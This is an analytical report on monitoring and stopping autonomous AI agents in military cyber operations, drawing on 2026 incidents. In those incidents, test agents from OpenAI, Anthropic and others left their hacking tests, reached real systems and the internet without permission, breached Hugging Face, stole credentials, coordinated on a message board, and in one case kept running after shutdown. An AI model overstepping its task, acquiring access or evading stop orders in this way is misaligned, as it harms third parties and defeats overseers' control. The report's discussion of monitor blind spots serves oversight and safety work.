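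Developers can also have a model read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down as it works. This reasoning sometimes shows drift explicitly, as when one agent wrote that "we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary" from the original task. OpenAI used this method to review a training run for the main model in the incident, and found that probing outside the task became more common as training went on. However, written reasoning can be misleading, and a monitor tuned to one kind of drift may miss another.

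For now, the time an agent has spent on a task without progress may be a more useful signal, though a cruder one. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to use the board when they had spent more effort on a task. A dashboard could therefore flag agents that have been stuck for a long time, without anyone having to judge their goals. If the port agent has failed for three hours to reach a supply server, someone should check what it is trying next.

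Richard and colleagues list goal-drift detection among the work that remains once an agent is in service. Staff can use a drift score to decide which trajectory to read first, but there is no agreed threshold for acting on it, so it is too immature to justify leaving an agent unsupervised.

### What people noticed in 2026, and when

Hugging Face detected the July attack before OpenAI did. The agents entered Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July. The company cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach, a blogger who analysed its later report. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to software that uses a language model to sort security signals. The attack became apparent only when several signals were considered together. The company then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It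 has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

OpenAI had more chances to notice. The table follows OpenAI's technical report.

| Date | What people or monitors noticed | What staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent use a message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | Leaders who handled the July alert were unaware of the board and its importance |
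| 27 June | A security monitor flagged scanning inside the research network | Responders traced it to the hacking test and the board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of an internal service; responders found that agents had taken control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security monitor flagged unusual use of internal accounts | Staff began stopping the tests and linked them to Hugging Face the next day |

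Agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, almost eight weeks before the alert that led OpenAI to understand the whole incident. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer, still unaware that its own agents were responsible. The monitors had worked several times, but the judgement on 27 June and the passing of information between teams failed, and a better sensor would not have fixed either problem.

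OpenAI had monitors that read chains of thought, but it was not running them on these tests. The company says its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It improved that version using lessons from the incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch an unfamiliar attack.

This disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests for similar cases. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which its models had entered real systems, which belonged to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a partner's test environment was misconfigured. The first incident was in April, the review began on 23 July, and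 Anthropic had found all three incidents by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed anything.

Evidence of the first breach had existed for about three months, and staff found it within two days of looking. Occasional spot checks would probably not have helped, because a random sample of 1,000 runs has only about a 4 percent chance of including any of the six bad runs among the 141,006. Software has to search every run for specific signs, such as a connection to a real organisation's network.

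OpenAI had a similar delay in learning that agents had accessed a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people. The agents accessed it in June, and the company found out in August.

Detection was much faster at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. Willison (2026) quotes its technical report as saying that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations from 25 to 28 July. CIR Magazine's *AI agents cross test boundaries in govt assessment* reports that AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident in about an hour. AISI then examined 122 runs of seven models. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that it found 19 actions outside the test's scope across ten runs, 17 of them in runs of one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5. The attempts failed, and AISI found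 no evidence of harm.

Ten runs in 122 is about 8 percent, but this figure does not show how often a fielded military tool would exceed its task. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately gave the agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI also had not explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. OpenAI also ran its tests with reduced safeguards, and says that the controls in its products can reduce its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

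All the alerts that interrupted an incident came from ordinary security monitoring of networks, accounts and services, while transcripts mostly helped people explain events afterwards. OpenAI had not switched on monitoring of an agent's reasoning, so the incidents do not show that such monitoring is useless. But these organisations owned the systems they were watching and could log almost everything, which a force cannot do when its agent is inside an enemy network.

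### What a quiet display proves

Capable models may be able to defeat some monitors. A display with no alerts means only that no monitor has detected a problem. How much this reassures a commander depends on how many problems the monitors would detect.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that an agent has left its task, and the monitor would catch 80 percent of such cases without ever raising a false alarm. If it stays quiet, the chance that the agent has left its task falls to:

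(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95) ≈ 1 percent

If the monitor would catch only 20 percent of cases, the chance is still about 4 percent, so the commander has learned almost nothing from an hour without an alert.

Staff can estimate the detection rate by staging violations, for instance by having a test agent contact a forbidden machine on a practice network. OpenAI is adding automated probes of this kind to check that its controls work. The display could then read "no alerts; 16 of 20 staged violations detected last week". The detection rate for real violations may be lower, because a model trying to avoid detection could be harder to catch than a scripted test. Monitors that draw on separate sources of evidence offer some protection, provided the agent cannot alter both sources.

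### When code or its effects spread

Malware that copies itself can spread beyond the target network. Stuxnet, which attacked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009, reached computers far from Natanz. Its designers had at least allowed for this. The code interfered with machinery only where it found particular Siemens control software, and it had an expiry date of 24 June 2012. Most infected computers elsewhere kept working normally. A display for such a tool should therefore count copies and harmful activations separately. Fifty thousand dormant copies may cause less harm than three active ones in a hospital, although owners would still have to remove the dormant copies.

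Old counts of affected machines are dangerous when code is spreading. If the last report showed five machines and the number can double every ten minutes, there could be 320 an hour later (5 × 2⁶). If the code has a reliable built-in limit of 300 machines, the display should read "5 an hour ago; up to 300 now". Without a limit, the commander has to plan for a number that keeps growing until someone restores contact.

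An attack can also harm systems that its code never reaches. If the port's hospital uses a login service that runs on a naval server, shutting down that server may lock doctors out of patient records, even though the count of affected civilian machines stays at zero. Staff can look for such effects from outside, for example by checking whether the hospital's appointments page still loads, although a page that loads is only weak evidence that the wards are working. They should start these checks before the attack so they can tell whether an outage is new.

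### When the agent cannot report back

Status reports can expose an intrusion, so a force may have the agent send short reports at long intervals, which delays news of problems. If the agent reports every six hours, a problem that starts at a random moment goes unreported for three hours on average. The agent could store its full record on the adversary's network for later collection, but the adversary might find the record and the target list in it.

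Some military networks have no outside connection, so an agent there may return no data. Silence could mean that the agent has finished, that the adversary has removed it, or that it is still running and has gone wrong. The commander's only evidence may be intelligence from other sources, which might arrive days later.

Limits that work without contact are essential in such cases. A force can give the agent permission that expires after, say, 30 minutes unless a signed message renews it. If the connection fails, the agent stops when its permission expires. An adversary could halt the operation by cutting the connection, but that may be acceptable when the alternative is an unsupervised agent on a network shared with a hospital. On an isolated network, where no renewal can arrive, the force has to fix the expiry time, targets and maximum number of machines before launch. The commander then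 has to judge the worst outcome those limits allow, because no one can use a dashboard to intervene after launch.

### What a stop mechanism needs

A stop order must reach every copy of the agent and every helper it has started, which requires a complete list of them. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. Six days later, while its whole company was working on the response, OpenAI found another version still running on its own computers.

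Staff need to be able to stop the agent without its cooperation, by cancelling its passwords, cutting its network access and ending its processes from outside. Inside an enemy network they may control none of these, so the time limit on the agent's permission has to be enforced by code that the agent cannot change.

Stopping an agent can also cause harm. An agent that halts halfway through moving a shared login service may leave both the navy and the hospital without one. Testers should therefore establish a safe way to stop for each kind of task, which might mean finishing the current change, undoing it or freezing at once. Staff need the record of changes to know what to undo.

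Staff must also respond to alerts quickly. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitor raised its alert at 12:03 UTC. By 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. The company now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Had both deadlines applied, staff would have paused the agents by about 13:03. Under this rule, staff should stop a test if they remain in doubt, whereas on 27 June the test continued because of doubt.

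An hour may be far too long for a military tool. If the port agent shuts down four machines a minute, it could shut down 240 in that time. The force could slow the agent down, require approval for each batch of ten machines, or let software pause it as soon as a serious alert appears. OpenAI is working on automatic pausing for when the people it alerts do not respond.

Someone also has to decide when the agent may start again. After the alert of 5 July, OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing two days later. Agents were back on the internet on 8 July because the repairs had not changed their behaviour. A restart rule should require staff to explain why the agent left its task, as well as how. Drills should also cover the restart and measure the time from the first alert until the last copy has stopped, because the time when an officer presses the button is a poor measure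 of how the shutdown or the restart went.

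## How commanders and operators use reliability information

When OpenAI's monitor flagged its agents on 27 June 2026, on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A commander's dashboard can fail in the same way, because someone has to read it, trust it to the right degree and act on it. The best evidence on how people do this comes from pilots, soldiers and members of the public, not from cyber staff.

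### Does it help to show how reliable a tool is?

Some of the closest experiments concern combat identification aids, which help a soldier tell friend from enemy. The aid sends a signal that a friendly soldier's transponder answers. If there is no answer, the aid reports "unknown", which could mean an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) had 24 people use a simulated aid at different levels of reliability and told half of them how reliable it was. Those who were told matched their reliance to the aid's actual reliability better than the others did.

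Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) found that people relied on an aid more appropriately when one symbol combined the target's identity with the aid's reliability than when the display showed the two separately. For the port tool, this suggests putting the strength of the evidence next to each machine's label instead of on another page. But the experimenters knew exactly how reliable their aid was because they had programmed its errors, whereas the port tool's error rate is an estimate from other networks.

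Reliability can also change from one moment to the next. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, gave 30 instructor pilots a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Each pilot flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw continual updates of its confidence. Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and judged the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work.

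That last advantage is the least likely to carry over to cyber operations. A pilot feels within seconds whether the aircraft is recovering, but an officer who has burned out a computer's circuits cannot reverse the decision and may never learn that it was wrong. The result applies better to a defender who blocks suspicious traffic and can unblock it if a legitimate service fails.

Trained soldiers cannot simply make up for a poor aid by looking harder. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* describes live-fire trials in which 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their sight and used an identification aid that was right either always or 60 percent of the time. The aid's reliability significantly affected friendly fire but not the number of threats the soldiers missed.

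### Who changes their mind on a machine's advice

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Participants had seven or ten seconds, and part of the picture was hidden. In most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

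People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent among people who knew somewhat more, and fell to 16 percent at the top of the scale. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The evidence for the top of the scale is thin, since only 25 participants answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly. The switching rates also include people who accepted good advice, so they don't measure error.

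Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets switched less often than the civilians, though the paper gives two sets of rates: 14 against 23 percent in its summary tables, and 6.5 against 11.6 percent in its text. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested as when told it was still in testing (8.5 against 4.6 percent), while the young civilians made almost no distinction. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated.

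There are reasons to doubt this reading. In the practice rounds the cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and the civilians 52 percent. The civilians were close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. The researchers also decided at random whether the advice was right, however they described the adviser, so the cadets were responding to a label that had nothing to do with accuracy in this experiment. Spain and Bliss (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, likewise found that their 41 participants were more willing to follow an aid presented as expert and highly confident.

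An officer who reads "extensively tested" on the port display may likewise trust the tool on the crane-control machines, which the tests never included.

The aircraft task also differs from cyber work in how easily people can check the advice. In the easier rounds, participants could compare the picture with a guide and see who was right. In some harder rounds, an identifying feature was completely hidden, so even careful participants could not tell. An analyst who has only a computer's name and traffic to go on often cannot check the advice either, and needs other evidence more than a change in attitude toward AI.

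### Why people stop responding to alarms

An officer who ignores an alarm may be unable to tell real faults from harmless events, or may simply want more evidence before acting. Signal detection theory separates the two. It calls the first sensitivity and measures it as:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. An officer who acts on 84 percent of real faults and 16 percent of harmless events has a d′ of 1 − (−1), or 2. If the officer grows sceptical and acts on only 50 percent of real faults and 2.3 percent of harmless events, d′ is 0 − (−2), which is still 2. The officer can tell faults from harmless events as well as before, but misses half of the faults because the criterion for acting is stricter.

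How strict should it be? Because faults are rare, most alerts can be false even when a monitor works well. If an officer wants to keep expected costs as low as possible, the rule is to act when:

strength of other evidence > false alerts per real alert × (cost of a needless stop / cost of ignoring a real fault)

The strength of the evidence is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the fault were real than if it were not. Evidence that is equally likely in both cases has a strength of 1.

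Suppose 11 of every 12 alerts are false, and ignoring a real fault does 50 times as much harm as a needless stop. The threshold is 11 × 1/50, or 0.22, so the officer should stop even without further evidence. But an officer who stops an operation 11 times for nothing will get complaints from everyone involved, while nobody may ever discover a fault the officer ignored. If the officer comes to see a missed fault as only five times as harmful as a needless stop, the threshold is 2.2, and the officer waits for more evidence. This is alarm fatigue, and telling people to be more vigilant does little about it because they keep learning the opposite from experience.

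A force can improve the monitor or make stopping easier. Ordering a ten-minute pause is easier than cancelling an operation. Unlike a general instruction to "use judgement", a written rule that requires a pause after certain alerts also protects the officer from blame.

Human-factors researchers distinguish compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means carrying on when it is silent. False alarms mainly weaken compliance, while missed faults mainly weaken reliance, so that staff go back to watching the raw data. If engineers raise an alarm's threshold to keep staff from ignoring it, the alarm will also miss more faults, and staff need to know that its silence is less trustworthy.

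### When the tool is nearly always right

Consistently good performance can lead people to rely too much on a tool. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

If the port tool mislabels one machine in 500 and an analyst checks 50 a day, the analyst will find no errors on about nine days in ten. Skipping the checks would usually have produced the same target list with much less work. After a few months, the analyst may also be out of practice at identifying machines by hand, and so slow to take over if the tool fails.

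Organisations can build this dependence into their routines. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot, an American air-defence missile system, which killed three people. Its automated tracking and identification had failed, and established practice was to default to the automatic settings. Rejecting a correct result can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the American warship USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that result and shot the aircraft down.

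As a precaution, analysts can classify some machines every week before they see the tool's answer. This takes time, but it keeps their skills in use and provides the force with labels that the tool has not influenced.

### What to put on the screen

A single colour or score is the quickest to read, and it suits a watch officer who needs to know whether anything needs attention. It is a poor basis for approving an attack because green may mean that every check passed, that the important checks passed, or that a sensor stopped reporting, and a hurried reader may take it as permission.

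A range is more useful for approval, especially when it is given as a number of machines. At the error rate found in the tests, "about 6 to 24 of the 300 may be civilian" is more relevant to the commander's decision than "precision 96 percent", though the 60 untested machines still need their own line. Designers must also decide when to show the uncertainty. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two designs for a military map on which software identifies targets. One puts the uncertainty in a label beside the target, and the other uses a dot that shows details when the user hovers over it. With 300 targets, labels could clutter the map, but an officer in a hurry may miss details that appear only on hovering.

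Reasons for an alert help if staff can check them. An analyst who reads "This address has not been confirmed since Tuesday" knows what to do next, whereas a list of the features that most influenced the model may only sound convincing. Romeo and Conti (2025), cited by Kahn and colleagues, report that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people with little background in AI. They favour designs that prompt users to verify an output independently.

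The display could also recommend an action. In another study of aircraft icing, Sarter and colleagues compared this approach with status displays, which describe the problem and leave the response to the pilot. Both kinds of display helped pilots when the information was accurate. When it was wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, especially when the display had told them what to do or the icing was unfamiliar. Sarter and colleagues recommend status displays for high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

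A reasonable compromise for the port tool would be to recommend only pauses and checks. Checking 60 machines by mistake usually just wastes time, while proceeding by mistake may lead to the loss of a hospital's records. This does not work for a defensive tool that has to stop an intruder within seconds, because pausing can do harm. For such a tool, the force has to decide on the response in advance.

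### One record, four readers

| Reader | Decision to make | What to show first |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Approve, limit or stop the operation | Likely number of wrong targets; machines outside the tests; time left to stop |
| Operator | Accept or question an output; pause the tool | Evidence for this label and its age; open alerts; the pause control |
| Legal adviser | Advise whether the facts support the legal judgement | Assumptions behind the harm estimate; protected sites; what nobody has checked |
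| Engineer | Find the cause of an alert and propose a repair | Raw logs; model and data versions; thresholds; missing data |

Commanders and engineers need different dashboards. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue in *Meaningful Human Command* that as machines become more autonomous, the human role shifts from controlling each action towards setting the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and then monitoring progress. On this view, the commander of the port operation should see how close the agent is to its limits rather than each command it runs. But an agent is only partly comparable to a human subordinate. A commander can usually question a lieutenant who misunderstands the purpose of an operation, while an agent's account of its own intentions is weaker evidence.

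All four screens should draw on the same record and let the reader open the details. Otherwise the commander may see a green status while the engineer is investigating a missing data feed. The legal adviser should also see changes to the underlying assumptions as they happen, because advice given during planning may rest on an error rate that analysts have since revised.

### The engineer posted with the unit

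The November 2025 workshop proposed that an engineer in the unit watch the model and warn the commander. An engineer can explain that an alert comes from a routine software update, notice that a sensor has stopped reporting, or answer a question that no designer anticipated. A commander with no technical training can ask the engineer, "Would you still trust this list?"

But one engineer cannot watch a tool day and night; continuous cover takes more than four people working 40 hours a week each. If the engineer works for the supplier, the warning also depends on someone whose employer wants the tool to look good. The supplier may also control the logs or withdraw its staff. According to the Lieber Institute's account of the workshop, states often buy AI from private companies that continue to service it, and participants complained that these companies largely lack expertise in the law of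 armed conflict. A force can reduce its dependence on the supplier by keeping its own access to the logs, training its staff to read them, and letting the engineer warn the commander without asking the company first.

A civilian engineer who does this job may also lose legal protection if the work counts as taking a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts only if it is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, causes that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against another. Experts dispute both the conditions and how they apply.

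Workshop participants disagreed about how long an engineer's participation lasts. Some thought engineers lose protection from attack only while they modify, retrain or update a system. Others thought they lose it for as long as they are available to do so, possibly their whole contract. If an engineer spends six months with the unit and two hours retraining the port tool, the engineer could be open to lawful attack for two hours under the first view and six months under the second.

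An engineer who only reads logs and warns the commander would presumably stay protected under the first view. That role is hard to keep separate in practice, because after a warning the commander will naturally ask the engineer to fix the tool. Working from another country may not help, since most participants considered location irrelevant. Posting a uniformed engineer avoids the dispute, as members of the armed forces are generally lawful targets anyway, but the force then has to recruit and keep people with these skills.

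### Knowing the tool as a handler knows a dog

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) thinks soldiers who work with opaque AI should be like dog handlers, who cannot see why a dog behaves as it does but know from long experience when it is likely to misbehave. He thinks familiarity matters more than transparency, and observes that pilots and tank commanders often sense that something is wrong with a machine before they can say what.

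His handlers would join while developers are still training the system. They would see its mistakes, try to trick or break it, and learn how retraining changes it. In the field they would decide whether conditions were safe enough to use it, and afterwards help repair it. An analyst with this background might remember that the port tool once confused backup servers with naval ones, and check a list full of backup servers more carefully. Handlers would also have seen many failures, which may offset the complacency that comes from watching a tool succeed every day.

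Wood argues by analogy and reports no experiment. He acknowledges that pet owners who sense something is wrong are not always good at predicting what the animal will do, and that some technical knowledge is necessary. Networked systems can also spread one error to many machines, and data poisoning has no close equivalent in dogs. Attachment to machines is another danger, and Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

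In cyber operations, the biggest weakness of judging a tool by intuition is poor feedback. A dog handler sees when the dog bites the wrong person, but an analyst may never learn which of the tool's labels were wrong. Without correction, the analyst can grow more confident but no more accurate. An update can also change a familiar tool overnight, and a backdoor may not affect its ordinary behaviour, so everyday use may not reveal it.

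Still, the handler approach conflicts only partly with using a dashboard. Wood rejects the belief that users must be able to see or explain a model's inner workings, and error rates require neither. He accepts that wide testing can show that an opaque system is capable and reliable. A force could also test his claim easily. Handlers would mark the labels that made them uneasy before anyone checked the labels, and analysts would later compare the error rates of marked and unmarked labels.

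### How to tell whether anyone is really checking

Human approval of every target doesn't show that anyone checked the tool's output. How often reviewers reject output is one possible sign of real oversight, but the rate doesn't show whether they rejected the right items. Suppose 20 of 200 labels are wrong and reviewers reject 20. The rejection rate is 10 percent whether they caught all 20 errors or chose at random, which would catch about two errors and discard about 18 correct labels. A rate near zero over thousands of outputs deserves investigation, but a required minimum would only encourage reviewers to reject outputs to meet it.

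Review times can show that an approval was too fast for a real check. If one person approves 300 labels in 20 minutes, each gets four seconds on average, which is too short to open a log and compare it with an address list. A long review time is weaker evidence that a check took place, because the reviewer may have been answering messages, so the software should also record which evidence the reviewer opened. Reliable logs would also help in public disputes. Kahn and colleagues say early reports that Israeli operators had only seconds to assess targets from Lavender, an AI system used in Gaza, were probably wrong, but outsiders cannot easily check this without the records.

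Staff can test reviewers more directly by planting errors. They mix cases with known answers into the work, some with wrong labels, and see what the reviewers do. For scoring, they could follow Kahn and colleagues' method, in which the reviewer answers first, then sees the tool's answer and may switch.

| When the reviewer and the tool disagree | Reviewer switches to the tool's answer | Reviewer keeps the first answer |
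|---|---|---|
| Tool is wrong | Automation bias | Correct rejection |
| Tool is right | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |

The rows for wrong and correct labels both matter, because a reviewer who rejects nine of ten wrong labels can look excellent on that row alone while also rejecting 20 of 30 correct ones. The nine out of ten is also weak evidence, since the 95 percent interval for so few cases runs from about 55 to nearly 100 percent.

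This scoring also leaves out cases in which the reviewer and the tool make the same mistake, because there is no disagreement to resolve. In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl of the Geneva Academy considers these cases especially dangerous. Her example is a system that looks for threats in how people move and flags a civilian with a disability who walks differently or uses an assistive device. An officer who shares the assumption built into the system about what a threat looks like is likely to miss the error. Greipl expects that time for review and other measures that force people to engage with an output will help but won't be enough. Planted cases should therefore include errors that look right to the reviewers, and someone outside the team should write them.

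Reviewers may look harder when they suspect a test, and they will find errors more easily if planted ones are much more common than real ones. Planted errors should therefore be rare and appear during both busy night watches and quiet mornings. The tests should run on a copy of the system, because a planted label that slipped into the live target list could lead to the destruction of a civilian computer the tests are meant to protect.

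Commanders need the same kind of test. An exercise controller could freeze a data feed while the display stays green, or raise a genuine alert ten minutes before a planned attack. The controller could then record whether anyone asks when the data last changed and how long the commander takes to order a pause.

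## What an alert or a record changes in law

Under the law of armed conflict, an alert is information, and its legal effect depends on when it arrives, how reliable it is and what the commander can still do about it. No rule requires a commander to stop an attack solely because of an alert.

Suppose the force plans to attack the 300 machines in the port at 03:00, sending the destructive command in six batches of 50, ten minutes apart. At 02:15 the dashboard shows an alert. The port reassigned some of its network addresses at midnight, and 40 addresses on the target list may now lead to different machines. Analysts can recheck all 40 in 25 minutes.

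### Before launch: is a further check feasible?

In the force's experience, about one in four such addresses leads to a new machine. The tool labelled 85 percent of the port's machines civilian, so if the new machines are a random selection, the force would hit eight or nine civilian machines by mistake (40 × ¼ × 0.85 = 8.5).

With 45 minutes left, the commander could hardly call a 25-minute check infeasible. In *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, Quéguiner (2006), then a legal adviser at the ICRC, writes that an attacker in doubt must get more information before launching an attack, and must update that information if time has passed since the planning stage. An attack based on mere suspicion that a target is military, Quéguiner adds, violates the principle of distinction. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation, also explains that parties cannot rely exclusively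 on earlier estimates of civilian harm when circumstances change.

If the alert came at 02:50, the check would finish at 03:15. The commander could still avoid any delay by moving the 40 addresses to the last batch, which leaves at 03:50. The commander could do this only because the alert identifies the affected machines. If it read only "address data out of date", the commander would have to hold back the whole attack or accept the risk for all 300.

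### During the operation: the duty to suspend or cancel

Suppose the alert arrives at 03:12, after the force has sent the command to 100 machines. Article 57(2)(b) of *Additional Protocol I* (1977) requires the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. The Cyber Law Toolkit discusses this duty as a precaution for cyber operations.

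The treaty does not define how strong the evidence must be. Quéguiner gives the example of an aircrew that is ordered to destroy a command centre and sees a protective emblem on the building. The crew must suspend the attack, report what it saw and ask for confirmation, and the attack stays suspended without new information that the target is military. On this approach, serious doubt is enough to require a pause, and the attacker cancels if the check fails to resolve it. In the port, there is a one-in-four chance that any of the 40 addresses has moved. One could argue that nothing has become apparent yet, but on Quéguiner's approach the force would hold back the 40 addresses and could continue with the others.

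NATO did something similar on 14 April 1999, after a series of strikes on a convoy in Yugoslavia. Its planners began to doubt that the convoy was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large groups. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes while a slower aircraft took a closer look, then cancelled it after reports that the convoy included civilian as well as military vehicles. Quéguiner approves of the pause but notes that the planners could still be liable, since they should have had these doubts before the first strikes. A force that knew the port reassigned addresses every midnight, but did not check for this until 03:12, would face the same criticism.

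The duty also binds the people who carry out an attack, so an operator who sees the alert cannot assume that the commander has dealt with it. The duty is harder to apply to proportionality. If an army needs to destroy every bridge over a river, a tank driver who considers only one bridge cannot judge the military advantage of the whole operation. Some lawyers conclude that the driver should simply follow orders, but Quéguiner argues that if civilians have taken refuge under the bridge, the driver must at least suspend the attack to let them leave or ask for the order to be confirmed. In the port, an operator might notice that the hospital's website has gone down after the second batch. The operator may not know how much the remaining 200 machines matter to the navy, and should pause and ask someone who does.

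The duty can continue after launch. NATO said at a briefing in April 1999 that a pilot had released a laser-guided weapon at a radar, then noticed a church nearby and steered the weapon into the woods. The duty may last for weeks with an agent that staff can still stop.

### Afterwards: what the commander knew

A force may learn three weeks after an operation that nine of the machines it destroyed belonged to a clinic. This alone does not prove that anyone broke the law, because a court has to judge the decision on the information available at the time.

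The classic example is Lothar Rendulic, a German general who retreated from Soviet forces through northern Norway in 1944. He ordered the evacuation of Finnmark, the northernmost province, and the destruction of its buildings, so that a pursuing army would find no shelter. The large-scale pursuit he feared never came. In 1948 an American military tribunal at Nuremberg found that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been necessary, but it acquitted him of this charge because he could honestly have believed, from the situation as it appeared to him, that it was urgent. The tribunal convicted him of other crimes.

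The Rendulic rule protects a commander who makes an honest mistake, but it is a poor defence for one who avoids information. In the same trial, the Hostages case, the tribunal held that commanders could not ordinarily deny knowledge of reports sent to their headquarters. If a report was plainly inadequate, they had to ask for more information. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia took a similar approach to proportionality in *Galić* (2003), asking what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected after making reasonable use of the available information.

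An alert on the commander's screen would therefore probably count as available information even if the commander never looked at it. A commander who missed one serious alert among 400 trivial ones would be harder to blame, since a reasonable commander might have missed it too. An investigator who already knows about the clinic will find the important alert at once and may wonder how anyone overlooked it. To apply the Rendulic rule fairly, the investigator needs to reconstruct the whole screen as it looked at 02:15, including the false alarms.

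### When the commander ignores the alert

Going ahead despite an alert can be lawful, for example if an intelligence officer had already confirmed the 40 addresses from another source at 02:05. A one-line note would be enough to explain this to an investigator. But skipping the check only to keep to the schedule would probably breach the duty to verify targets, and the log would make the breach easy to prove.

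A breach of this duty is not always a crime. For the most serious violations in attacks, Article 85(3) requires that the attacker acted wilfully and caused death or serious injury. Destroying the clinic's computers would not meet this test if nobody was hurt, though other war crimes do not require injury. The log would also be weaker evidence of a crime than of carelessness, because it shows that the commander knew some addresses might be wrong, not that the commander knew a particular machine belonged to a clinic. International courts have differed on whether recklessness is enough.

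### When the alert is false and delay costs lives

Suppose some of the 300 machines help guide missiles at soldiers landing nearby. The commander holds back the 40 doubtful addresses, and the check finds all of them correct. In those 25 minutes, missiles kill 12 soldiers.

The commander's decision to wait did not break the rules on attacks, because those rules restrict attacks but do not require them. Superiors may still ask whether it was a good decision, but they should judge it on what the commander knew at 02:15. Otherwise, officers will learn that pausing can hurt their careers.

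The commander might instead skip the check to protect the soldiers. The danger to them is a military consideration that could make even a short delay infeasible. But Wolf points out that an attack without the precaution must still meet the minimum standards of distinction and proportionality. Even in an emergency, the commander may not attack on a guess. The law sets no percentage that separates a guess from sufficient certainty, and lawyers could disagree about a target with a three in four probability of being military. The best option may be to attack the other 260 at once, especially if they include the machines that guide the missiles.

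### When nobody provided a monitor

There may have been no alert because the force had no software to detect reassigned addresses. A commander who had no reason to suspect the problem may have acted lawfully, but a commander who knew that nobody was monitoring the addresses had to allow for the risk that some had been reassigned, for example by ordering analysts to confirm them by hand or by attacking fewer machines.

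A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal described two duties that apply here. As Wolf quotes it, a commander must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate information on potential targets, and must direct forces to use the available technical means to identify them. According to Quéguiner, the law requires a party to systematically use the most effective means of reconnaissance reasonably available, but does not oblige it to own sophisticated ones.

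A force that owned a suitable monitor but left it switched off, as OpenAI did in its 2026 hacking tests, would therefore be hard to defend. A force that never bought an expensive monitor is in a stronger position. The case is harder to judge when the force's own engineers could have written the address check in an afternoon. It seems reasonable to call such a check available, but no court appears to have decided the point for monitoring software.

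### Command responsibility

Besides answering for their own decisions, commanders can be criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes under the doctrine of command responsibility. Suppose an operator deliberately adds the clinic's machines to the target list. Under Article 86 of Protocol I, the operator's superiors are responsible if they knew, or had information that should have enabled them to conclude, that the operator was committing or about to commit a breach, and if they failed to take all feasible measures to prevent or punish it. Article 87 requires states to ensure that commanders prevent breaches, suppress them where necessary and report them.

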